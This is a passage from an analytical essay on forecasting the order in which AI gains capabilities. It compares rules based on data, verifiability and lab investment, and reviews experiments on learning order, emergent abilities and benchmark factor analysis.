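Autor's *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024) in effect limits the original rule to computing before AI. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes, Autor describes earlier computers as faultless at routine procedures and poor at anything that needs tacit knowledge, and calls AI's abilities "precisely the inverse".

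### Recorded examples

If machines learn from examples, the supply of examples may determine which capabilities come first. People had already written a vast amount of text for their own purposes, and OpenAI could collect it cheaply to train GPT-3. No comparable archive exists for movement. A video of someone folding a shirt does not record how hard the fingers press or how the cloth pulls back, so robotics teams have to gather much of their data with physical machines.

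Rough arithmetic shows how slowly a robot can collect training data. The Berkeley robot of 2010 at first took 20 minutes to fold a towel. Working day and night at that speed, it would need about 46 years to make 1.2 million attempts, the number of photographs in AlexNet's training set. A hundred robots that took two minutes each would need 17 days. A system may learn more or less from a folding attempt than from a photograph, but the difference between 46 years and 17 days depends on engineering and money.

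Translation supports this rule most clearly, because the task stays the same while the amount of data varies. The summary of Wei's talk lists translation between languages with plenty of recorded text as a strength of AI, and describes progress on other languages as slower.

Research mathematics is a counterexample to the rule that capabilities come first where training data is plentiful. Very few proofs of famous open problems exist for a model to learn from, and Erdil called the shortage of good data the only roadblock in research. AI produced such proofs within two years of that claim anyway. DeepMind's AlphaZero had already mastered chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games.

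Defenders of the rule can reply that self-play games are also data, and Erdil did expect paid human work and computer-generated examples to fill the gap. But if manufactured data counts, the rule becomes a claim about which data are easy to make. A computer must be able to tell good examples from bad ones to make its own.

Collecting examples can also be dangerous. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss systems that have to learn from real-world failures, such as self-driving cars and agents that book travel. Developers must wait for those failures, and customers may not want to suffer them. Narayanan thinks the harm errors cause matters separately from the supply of data. He finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than shopping agents, because shopping agents take costly actions in the world.

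Cotra asks what would happen if skills learned from games, code and simulations carried over to such tasks. Data about the task itself would then matter much less, and Narayanan agrees that this would be strong evidence against his view. Outsiders find it hard to test whether the skills carry over, because they do not know what the companies train their models on.

### Checkable answers

Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI is easiest to train on tasks whose solutions are easy to check. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

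He gives five conditions. People must agree on what a good solution is, checking one must take only seconds, and many must be checkable at once. The check must also closely match true quality, and it should be able to rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Preparation can help a task meet these conditions. A contest problem becomes trivial to check once someone supplies the answer, and a program becomes easier to check once someone writes tests for it.

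Checking matters because of reinforcement learning, a method in which a model improves through trial and error. A simple version works like this:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer is known, say 42, and writes eight solutions. It chooses its words partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with 42 and awards 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The program takes the average. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below.
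4. The training software adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the choices in the correct solutions become slightly more likely, and those in the wrong ones slightly less.
5. The software repeats this with many other problems.

Nobody has to read the solutions, so a laboratory can run the process millions of times. But if all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 57 per cent chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has only an 8 per cent chance. Checkability alone therefore cannot determine the order, because a model also has to succeed occasionally before it can improve.

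Karpathy's essay requires that a learner be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each one. These requirements explain why laundry is hard better than a rule about checking alone. Anyone can judge a folded shirt at a glance, but somebody has to crumple it again before the next attempt, and every attempt takes time.

Mathematics fits the rule well, although contest problems and open problems fit it in different ways. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes coding tasks that come with their own tests from contest mathematics, where the checker must already know the answer. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, but Lean can check a complete formal proof. Even so, a model needed 17 hours to translate OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, far longer than the few seconds Wei has in mind. Models probably gained much of their skill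 on problems with quick checks and then applied it to problems without them.

Code fits too, as long as passing the tests is the whole task. Keles points out that automatic checks depend on what a person decided to test, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. Karpathy had this problem with an app he built using an AI agent. Customers signed in with one account and paid through another, and the agent matched payments to customers by email address. Anyone who used a different address for each would have lost the credits they paid for. A test customer who used the same address for both would not have revealed the fault.

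According to this rule, law should lag behind. Narayanan's essay for AI as Normal Technology suggests the lack of quick checks as one possible reason AI has mastered chess but not legal reasoning. A program can play millions of games and immediately learn who won each one, but nothing can grade millions of legal arguments immediately and accurately. Yet The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Scouting Report*, a podcaster's lecture to law students, reported in 2026 that the best models matched professionals on the legal part of GDPval, a benchmark of realistic work tasks. This result seriously weakens the rule but doesn't refute it, because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary documents, and drafting a good memo is not the same as winning a case in court.

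Essay writing is the clearest case where the rule fails. Wei uses essays as an example of something that can take longer to check than to write, yet AI wrote passable school essays by 2023, two years before it won gold at the mathematical olympiad.

Karpathy replies that models can still learn tasks that can't be checked automatically, either by imitation or by carrying over skills from other tasks, but that these methods are weaker. Models learned to write competent essays by imitation, and went beyond that standard in mathematics through checkable rewards. On this view, data determines which abilities reach an ordinary human level first, and the ones that can be checked automatically go past it. The amendment is sensible, but Karpathy made it after models could already write competent essays. Karpathy also thinks that several models acting as judges could supply a usable reward for writing.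 If they can, the difference between essays and mathematics will shrink.

Wei's evidence has the same weakness as the evidence for Moravec's paradox. He observes that AI has solved most benchmarks and that nearly all popular ones are easy to check, but he adds that a benchmark has to be easy to check to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check, so they cannot show that AI learns such tasks more slowly.

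### What laboratories choose to work on

Karpathy later added a second factor, guessing in the interview that AI's strengths depend on whether "labs care" as well as on whether tasks are "verifiable". Companies build training exercises for work that customers will pay for, such as programming. They could probably build equally checkable exercises for many other skills, but see little use in them. Predicting the order of breakthroughs therefore partly means predicting what companies will spend money on.

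Karpathy illustrates this with chess. OpenAI's models became much better at it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many people assumed that chess had improved along with everything else. Karpathy believes that someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data to the training set, although his source is something he remembers reading online. A forecaster who extended the general trend would not have predicted the jump, because it depended on one team's decision.

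Neglected games are the natural test of the investment rule, since they can be as easy to practise and score as the games AI has mastered. The best-known example is Angry Birds, which meets all three of Karpathy's conditions because a computer can restart a level at once, play it thousands of times and read the score. DeepMind put a large team to work on Go and won within a few years, but perhaps no large laboratory has seriously attempted Angry Birds. Nobody has a commercial reason to pay for an attempt, so the game cannot yet confirm the rule.

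Money has not always been enough to produce a capability on schedule. Car makers and technology companies spent years working on driverless cars in pursuit of a huge market, and missed most of the dates they had promised. Someone defending the rule could reply that spending speeds up progress only once a workable method exists, and that driving also needed near-perfect reliability, but the forecaster would then have to predict when the method will arrive, which is the original problem.

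Spending also depends partly on expected success. Laboratories put money into mathematics and code because they could see that reinforcement learning worked there. When a well-funded field then advances quickly, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the progress the money caused.

Karpathy tells company founders that they can choose a field where answers can be checked but which the large laboratories have ignored, build their own exercises in it, and train a model on them. If he is right, models could suddenly gain abilities in such fields, and the timing would depend on when somebody decides to try.

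### Where the rules conflict

The table applies four of the rules to the same tasks. It leaves out investment because applying that rule requires a spending forecast. For Moravec's paradox, the table uses Erdil's reasoning about evolution without his adjustment for data, and for checkability, Karpathy's three conditions.

| Task | Moravec's paradox | Routine tasks first | Plentiful examples | Checkable answers | Reached |
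|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | Late | Late | Early | Early | 2012 |
| Writing a school essay | Early | Late | Early | Late | 2023 |
| Solving a famous open mathematics problem | Early | Late | Late | Early | 2026 |
| Folding laundry | Late | Late | Late | Late | Not yet |

The rules conflict on every task except laundry. The routine-task rule puts all four tasks late, so it cannot order them. Each of the other three rules would have put laundry after at least two of the other tasks. Researchers who in 2016 expected robots to fold clothes within about six years might have been more cautious if they had used one of those three.

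The labels are less reliable than they look, because they are easy to choose once the results are known. In 2016 someone might reasonably have called laundry checkable, since a camera can inspect a folded shirt and a robot can practise all night, and mathematics rich in examples, since libraries hold centuries of published proofs.

Forecasts made before the events are better evidence, but few exist. Moravec, writing in 1988, before machines could recognise everyday objects, was right that mobility would stay difficult but wrong about how long perception would stay difficult. It is harder to credit him for being right about reasoning, because the programs he admired worked very differently from the language models that later solved open problems. In 2003, well before driverless taxis, Autor and colleagues gave driving and reading handwriting as examples of tasks that were hard to automate,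 and both were eventually automated.

Erdil put mathematics on his early list before the olympiad gold medal and the proofs of 2026, but after AI had reached silver standard at the olympiad. Wei proposed his law in 2025, after most of the benchmark results he cites for it but before the Millennium proofs. Karpathy's essay was out by 16 November 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted it, and his remark about what laboratories care about followed in 2026. By then AI's lead in mathematics and code was widely recognized.

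Most of these rules describe the method that was succeeding when they were proposed. Routine tasks came first when people wrote programs by hand, and Ng's one-second rule suited networks that labelled pictures. Plentiful examples mattered most when models learned mainly by imitating text, and checkability became more important with reinforcement learning. Karpathy accepts this, since he presents checkability as the successor to the older test of whether someone could specify the work. A forecaster who relies on checkability today also assumes that no new method will replace reinforcement learning before the forecast date.

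Some of the conflicts concern tasks that AI has not yet mastered. *AI in 2025*, another account of Wei's talk, reports that he thought AI could automate AI research by 2027, while plumbing and hairdressing would probably remain very hard. Erdil's theory predicts the same order, so even if this forecast comes true, it will not show which of the two rules is better.

These rules might give different predictions for senior management. Erdil expects AI to take over parts of it fairly early, because the best managers are so much better than typical ones. Checkability suggests that this will happen late, because a strategy can take years to succeed or fail and luck affects the result. But testing this requires a careful definition of good management. Narayanan points out to Cotra that running a company well means having an edge over competitors, and if they all use the same AI, it gives none of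 them an edge.

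## Experiments on the order in which neural networks learn skills

The history of AI has happened only once, so nobody can tell whether AI would master chess before image recognition if it happened again. Neural networks are easier to study because researchers can train the same design many times from different random starting points and test it at every stage. If every copy learns skills in the same order, that order comes from the task or the training method rather than from luck.

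### Different networks, similar order

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, ran this kind of experiment, mostly with networks that classify pictures. In one, they trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs. Each copy started with different random settings and received the photographs in a different random order. Throughout training, they recorded which photographs each copy classified correctly.

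The researchers calculated the share of the 27 copies that got each photograph right. For most photographs, either almost every copy was right or almost none was, from the first few passes through the data until the end. If the copies had learned independently and each had reached 60 per cent accuracy, about 16 of the 27 would have been right on a typical photograph, and between 11 and 21 on nearly all photographs.

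A photograph's accessibility score is the share of copies that get it right, averaged over the whole of training. The score is higher the earlier the copies learn the photograph. If no copies are right at the first check, half at the second, and all at the third and fourth, the score is (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.625.

Scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50 copies had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, a different design. It was 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, which makes almost twice as many errors as ResNet-50. ResNet-50 first learned the photographs that AlexNet could learn and then learned harder ones. The team also found a shared order in networks that sorted programming questions by topic.

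But the shared order disappeared with some artificial data. Copies that learned to classify synthetic striped patterns did so in different orders. When the team gave photographs random labels, networks could still memorise them all, but each copy did so in its own order. AdaBoost, a learning method that combines many simple classifiers and is not a neural network, learned a set of small photographs in an order whose correlation with the networks' order was only 0.35. When the team gave AdaBoost features from a trained image network instead of raw pixels, it became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05.

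Hacohen and colleagues found that the same example could be easy to learn in one dataset and hard in another, but they did not explain what makes a photograph easy. The finding is discouraging for anyone looking for a rule that predicts the order of learning, because such a rule is supposed to depend on the task alone.

### The order of skills in language models

Classifying different photographs is all one kind of task, but a forecaster has to compare different kinds. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison, using language models whose developers had published copies saved during training. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

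The team wrote 53 simple tasks and combined some of them into 38 composite ones. For example, turning "run" into "running" is a simple task, while turning it into "RUNNING" is composite because it also requires capital letters. The team tested about 20 saved copies of each model and dated each skill by the first copy that scored above 80 per cent.

The average rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned skills was 0.81, and the 45 pairs ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying text came first, followed by simple changes to words and finding facts in a passage, then logic and basic world knowledge, and then multi-step arithmetic. The order was also similar when the training data differed moderately. The correlation was 0.87 between Amber, which was trained mainly on ordinary language, and Crystal, whose training mix was oriented towards code.

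The result depends on what counts as learning a skill. If a model has to reach 80 per cent of its own best score rather than a fixed 80 per cent, the average correlation falls to 0.50, and the least similar pair shows almost no correlation. Emmy Liu and colleagues suggest that the relative standard is misleading because a weak model can meet it while being bad at the task. Milestones are also fixed standards, so the higher correlation under the fixed standard is more relevant to forecasting.

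The networks usually learned a composite skill after both of its components, but in 19 of 76 cases they learned it before one component, and in another three they learned it before both. So the expected order failed more than a quarter of the time, even though researchers had built the composite tasks out of the component tasks.

Emmy Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, who found that language models learn mathematical skills in an order that correlates with the human curriculum, even though the training data came in random order. This agrees with Jason Wei's observation that tasks that are easier for people are generally easier for AI, at least within a single field.

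### Skills as discrete units

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation for why different models would learn skills in a similar order. They were trying to explain why, as language models grow, their loss (average error in predicting the next piece of text) falls smoothly and predictably while some individual abilities seem to appear suddenly.

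"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that models learn discrete units, called quanta. A unit might be a fact or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list, and a model has either learned it or not. Some units improve predictions more often than others, and the paper hypothesizes that a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. It also assumes that their usefulness follows a power law, with the unit ranked k helping with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α + 1), where α is a positive constant.

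A small example shows how this produces a smooth average. Suppose the skill ranked k decides 1/(k(k + 1)) of all predictions, so the first decides half of them, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. A prediction is right if the model has learned the relevant skill and wrong otherwise. Once the model has learned the first n skills, its overall error is the total share of the remaining skills, which is 1/(n + 1).

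| Skills learned | Overall error | Success where skill 5 decides | Success where skill 20 decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 19 | 5.0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |

When the model learns skill 20, its success rate on the predictions that need that skill jumps from 0 to 100 per cent, but its overall error falls by only about a quarter of a percentage point, too little for someone watching that figure to notice.

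The general version works the same way. If learning a unit cuts the loss on the relevant predictions from b to a, the average loss after n units is approximately

a + c(b − a)/n^α,

where c depends only on α. The example corresponds roughly to α = 1. For real language models, Michaud and colleagues estimated from the way loss falls with size that α is about 0.083. At that rate, doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by only about 6 per cent.

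They tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, a few of them far more common than the rest. Each input contained a string of 100 zeros and ones, plus a marker for the subtask. The network had to decide whether the number of ones in the three positions assigned to that subtask was odd or even. Networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while average loss fell along a smooth curve.

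Real text fits the theory less neatly. For most words, predictions improved at several model sizes rather than at just one. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by supposing that most words depend on several units, but they acknowledge that learning might be gradual. They also tried to find the units in a small language model by grouping similar predictions. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the test could not have ruled out much.

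If the theory is right, a forecaster could predict when a model will acquire a skill by estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text. The theory also offers a reason for the rule that capabilities with plentiful examples come first, and makes the rule more exact. But this frequency is hard to estimate before any model has the skill.

Even someone who knew exactly how often each skill appears in the training data might be able to predict only the order in which a network learns the skills, not when it learns each one. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a group that included Michaud trained a network on two tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, though they had reason to expect it to take ten times as long. The network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one.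 They call this the domino effect.

In a simplified model, the delay between learning the common task and learning the rarer one depended on the training algorithm. With the simplest algorithm, the time needed to learn the rarer task grew in proportion to its rarity. Another algorithm changes every parameter by the same amount and uses the data only to choose whether each one goes up or down. The common task determines nearly all of these choices until the network has learned it, and then the rarer task does, so the delay is about the same however rare the second task is.

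### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 researchers disagreed about whether individual abilities could be predicted at all. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that such abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

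Arithmetic was a prominent example. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* describes how versions of GPT-3 with 100 million parameters or more did no better than chance at multi-digit addition until performance jumped at 13 billion. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters and four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion. The sizes at which these abilities appeared were surprising, but addition with fewer digits came first, as expected.

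Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps in the models' abilities came from how researchers scored the answers. Under the usual scoring, a sum with one wrong digit gets no credit. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three counted correct digits instead, performance improved gradually as models got larger.

If a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any mistake ruins the answer, the chance of completing the task is p²⁰.

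| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 35.8% |
| 0.99 | 81.8% |

Accuracy per step rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95, but success on the whole task rises from about 1 per cent to 36 per cent. An evaluator who tested the weakest model on 50 such tasks would have a better than even chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the model lacked the ability completely.

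Quanta Magazine adds that other scientists thought this did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. People who need a sum need every digit to be right, so a sudden jump in fully correct answers is a real change in the model's usefulness. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer measure shows it rising steadily. By October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) described the suddenness as contested, because scores for exact answers jump while the probability a model gives to each correct piece of text rises smoothly.

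Milestones are usually all-or-nothing, like full marks on the Putnam exam, so they can arrive suddenly even when the underlying skill improves slowly. A forecaster who measures that skill in advance has some warning, but also needs to know how many steps the task has and to estimate the model's accuracy on each step precisely. On a 20-step task, accuracy of 0.97 per step instead of 0.95 raises the chance of success from 36 to 54 per cent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which real steps are not, since a model may notice a mistake and correct it.

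Another explanation for the jumps does not depend on scoring. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes an argument that larger models are predictably better at using examples in a prompt, and that further training makes them better at following instructions. If so, many apparently separate jumps have the same cause, and a forecaster should expect them to happen together.

### Predicting a single ability

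A smooth loss curve has not been a good guide to performance on individual tasks. Emmy Liu and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), for the finding that loss does not directly correlate with task performance.

The researchers also compared the patterns of activity inside a model as it performed different tasks, and found that tasks with similar patterns had similar learning curves. They left out one composite task at a time and predicted its learning curve from those of the other tasks. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions scored an average of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. For one model, the prediction scored 0.99 for translating French into English in capital letters, but only 0.51 for translating English into French in capitals.

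The team recorded the patterns only when the model answered correctly, so this requires a model that can already do the task. The method can reconstruct when that model learned a skill, but it cannot predict when AI will first acquire a skill that no model has.

### A two-layer test of jaggedness

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) studied why a network that performs well on average still fails on particular inputs. Nobody knows exactly which intermediate results a task requires in a large language model, so Tsiokos invented a game in which they are known.

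Each round of the game has a board with five slots. Each of four records adds a weight to one slot, and the lower layer of the task is to find the total weight in each slot. The upper layer is to predict the next board, for which only the first slot matters. A total of 24 or more in that slot turns a hidden switch on, 12 or less turns it off, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board has a 50 per cent chance of a low total in the first slot and a 25 per cent chance of a high one. When it is on, these chances are reversed. Predicting well requires the first slot's total and a memory of earlier boards.

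Tsiokos trained small networks on the prediction alone, without giving them the totals, and used a probe, which is a simple classifier, to test whether each total could be recovered from the numbers inside the network. The probe's accuracy rose from 26–37 per cent before training to 97–98 per cent afterwards for the first slot, but fell from 24–37 per cent to 5–10 per cent for the other four. When Tsiokos changed the game so that any slot could matter, the probe recovered all five totals with 88–95 per cent accuracy. The networks seemed to acquire the parts of the lower skill that the upper one required.

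In ordinary play, the networks' predictions were nearly perfect on average. Tsiokos then tested them on sequences built so that up to eight boards with middling totals followed a high or low one. The worst predictions were off by 25 percentage points, as large an error as using the odds for the wrong switch setting. The probability of eight middling boards in a row is about 1 in 65,000, so a network can fail on such long runs and still have an excellent average.

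In another set of networks, most mistakes about the current board occurred when the total was close to one of the two cutoffs. This was true of 57 of the 58 mistakes in one copy, 289 of 328 in another and all 87 in the third.

Further experiments changed one thing at a time. Tsiokos trained networks to report the totals as well as predict the next board, then connected the reported totals to the part that made the prediction. In the three copies, the number of misread boards fell from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39. Before this change, the networks had worked out many totals correctly but had not made full use of them. In another experiment, three copies of a network that calculated the totals perfectly on 1,555 test cases received one more training step, on the prediction alone. Afterwards they were right on only 393, 5 and 518 cases.

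Gans attributed jaggedness to gaps between the points a system knows. Tsiokos argues that such gaps cannot be the whole explanation, because connecting the totals reduced mistakes without changing the training data. But some networks still failed when they received the exact totals, and the cause of those failures is unknown. The networks were also tiny, with about 40,000 parameters, and each condition had only three copies.

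Tsiokos's results suggest why knowing a model's component skills may not be enough to predict when it will gain a larger one, though Tsiokos did not measure the order in which the networks learned skills. A model can have a component skill without using it, and it can lose one when training moves on to something else.

### When the training recipe changes

Most of these experiments kept the general training method the same, but developers often change it. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), a model trained on formal logic before ordinary text averaged 87.4 per cent across 17 tasks, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained only on ordinary text.

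That difference was barely visible in perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, which was only about 1 per cent lower for the logic-trained model. A model that began with a different kind of symbolic data had the same perplexity as the logic-trained one but averaged only 80.3 per cent on the tasks. Two models can therefore predict text equally well and still differ considerably in skill, depending on what they learned first, though these averages do not show whether the order of skills changed.

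Larger changes of method are more likely to change the order, as AdaBoost did with photographs. Emmy Liu's team studied language models that all learned by predicting text. Laboratories have since added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which lets a developer make a rare skill common in training. If models learn skills in order of how often those skills help, the developer can change the order by choosing different practice problems. Researchers cannot predict which problems a laboratory will choose from an order measured in the earlier models.

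A shared order is most useful for predicting the skills of the next model in a series built the same way. If small models in the series learn one skill well before another, a larger one will probably do the same. The breakthroughs that surprised forecasters mostly involved bigger changes, such as the move from hand-written search to deep learning. None of these experiments involved training a robot, so they cannot explain why AI mastered contest mathematics before laundry.

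## What benchmark scores show about progress across skills

Companies build each new model differently, so an order of learning measured in one series of networks may not hold across released models. But researchers test released models on many of the same benchmarks, and the scores show whether skills improve together or at different speeds. A forecaster can rank the tests by difficulty and expect models to pass the easier ones first if skills improve together, but that ranking is much less useful if they improve at different speeds.

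### A general factor and what remains

Psychologists have asked the same question about people for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain it (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Factor analysis grew out of his work. According to *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), it separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each one. An invented example with four models and three tests shows how this works.

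| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 32 | 8 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 28 | 52 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 48 | 72 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 92 | 68 | 80 |

The mean score on each test is 50. The total variation, which is the sum of the squared distances of all twelve scores from 50, is 7,152. If each model had scored its own average on every test, the sum would have been 6,000. One number per model, the general factor, therefore accounts for 6,000/7,152, or 84 per cent, of the variation.

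The other 16 per cent is a contrast between coding and images. Models A and D score 12 points above their average in coding and 12 below it in images, while B and C do the reverse. This share is small, but it can change which model reaches a milestone first. For example, D is the best model overall, but only C scores above 70 on images.

With real data, a computer calculates how much weight each test gets. Principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation, then the one that explains the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

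### How much one factor explains

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reported an early analysis of this kind, using base models, which have learned only to predict text. The first component was a weighted average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly emphasised programming. Together, the three explained about 97 per cent of the variation in scores.

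Other analyses also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Krakauer took his scores mostly from developers' reports and outside evaluations. He also cites a larger study by Ilić and Gignac.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
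| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, the first component typically explains 40 to 60 per cent. Models look more uniform partly because newer ones are better than older ones at almost everything. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line of score against release date for each test and analysed only the deviations from it. The first component still explained 77 per cent. A model that scored above the line for its release date on one test usually did so on the others.

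Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Release dates inflate these figures, because a 2019 model will score below a 2025 one on almost any test.

Researchers disagree about how many smaller factors are real. They usually keep only factors larger than random data of the same size would produce. By this standard, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* keeps one factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) keeps three, although the first explains almost 70 per cent of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) keeps five. The count probably depends on which tests each team collected, since a factor for vision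 can appear only if several tests involve vision.

After removing the general factor from his five tests, Krakauer found that seven of the ten pairs had negative correlations, with an average of −0.24. Most of this negative correlation comes from the arithmetic of removing the factor, so it is weak evidence that models trade one skill for another. His general factor weights the five tests almost equally, so it is close to their average. The differences between five scores and their average must add up to zero, which is enough to force the average correlation among those differences to about −1/4.

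The pairs whose correlations stayed positive are more informative. Contest mathematics correlated with hard science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic problems correlated with writing short programs (0.53). Among models of similar general ability, those that did unusually well on one test in a pair also tended to do well on the other.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since companies began training models to reason at length. On four tests, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024. Four models are far too few to establish a change. They can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

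### What the second component measures

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined a broader and newer set of benchmarks. The first component explained only about half the variation in scores, and the second was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name.

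Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one factor dominates, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. A single underlying ability may govern performance on all the tests, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. Or there may be many unrelated abilities, which companies work on all at once because customers want them all.

The two explanations imply different orders of progress. If there is a single ability, models will improve even at tasks nobody trains them for, and will master them roughly in order of difficulty. If there are many abilities, a neglected skill will not improve until a company spends money on it, as the investment rule predicts.

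Epoch AI counts Claude's pattern of scores as slight evidence that models have many separate abilities rather than one general ability, because Anthropic's focus on coding had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. A better test would be whether general ability predicts scores on a benchmark for an unusual skill that no company has trained for. But outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot tell which skills qualify.

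### Predicting when models will pass a test

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on one scale. They assume that a model's score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the slope, which is larger when the questions are closer to one another in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The team used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and a computer adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the formula matched the scores as closely as possible.

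The fit is good for such a simple formula. When the team held back a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest, the predictions explained about 86 per cent of the variation. Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

On the original scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, and the best models were improving by about 0.55 a year. We can use these numbers to convert a test's difficulty into a date, counted from GPT-5. The two tests below are invented.

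| Test | Difficulty | Slope | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Y | 3.2 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Models reach 50 per cent on X before Y because X is easier on average, but they reach 90 per cent on Y first because X includes some much harder questions. So even if a single factor drives every score, a forecaster needs to know each benchmark's slope as well as its difficulty, and the order can depend on the score a milestone requires.

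Ho and colleagues estimate that the pace of progress roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. If every score depended on one factor, a faster pace would bring all the dates forward but leave the tests in the same order.

The formula's predictions typically miss by about ten percentage points. Near the 50 per cent mark, the best models gain that much in about four months on X and six weeks on Y. The formula can therefore separate tests that models would pass years apart, but it cannot reliably order tests they would pass within a few months of each other.

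Estimating a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores works worst for new benchmarks, which are the ones forecasters care about most. Until models start to do well on a new benchmark, nearly all their scores are close to zero, and many different difficulty estimates fit those scores equally well. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. They ranked FrontierMath's Tier 4 among the hardest, and nine months later GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of it. That result is consistent with an overestimate, but unexpectedly fast progress would also explain it.

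Models' scores also differ from the formula's predictions in consistent ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at fixing software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern.

### Abilities that the benchmarks leave out

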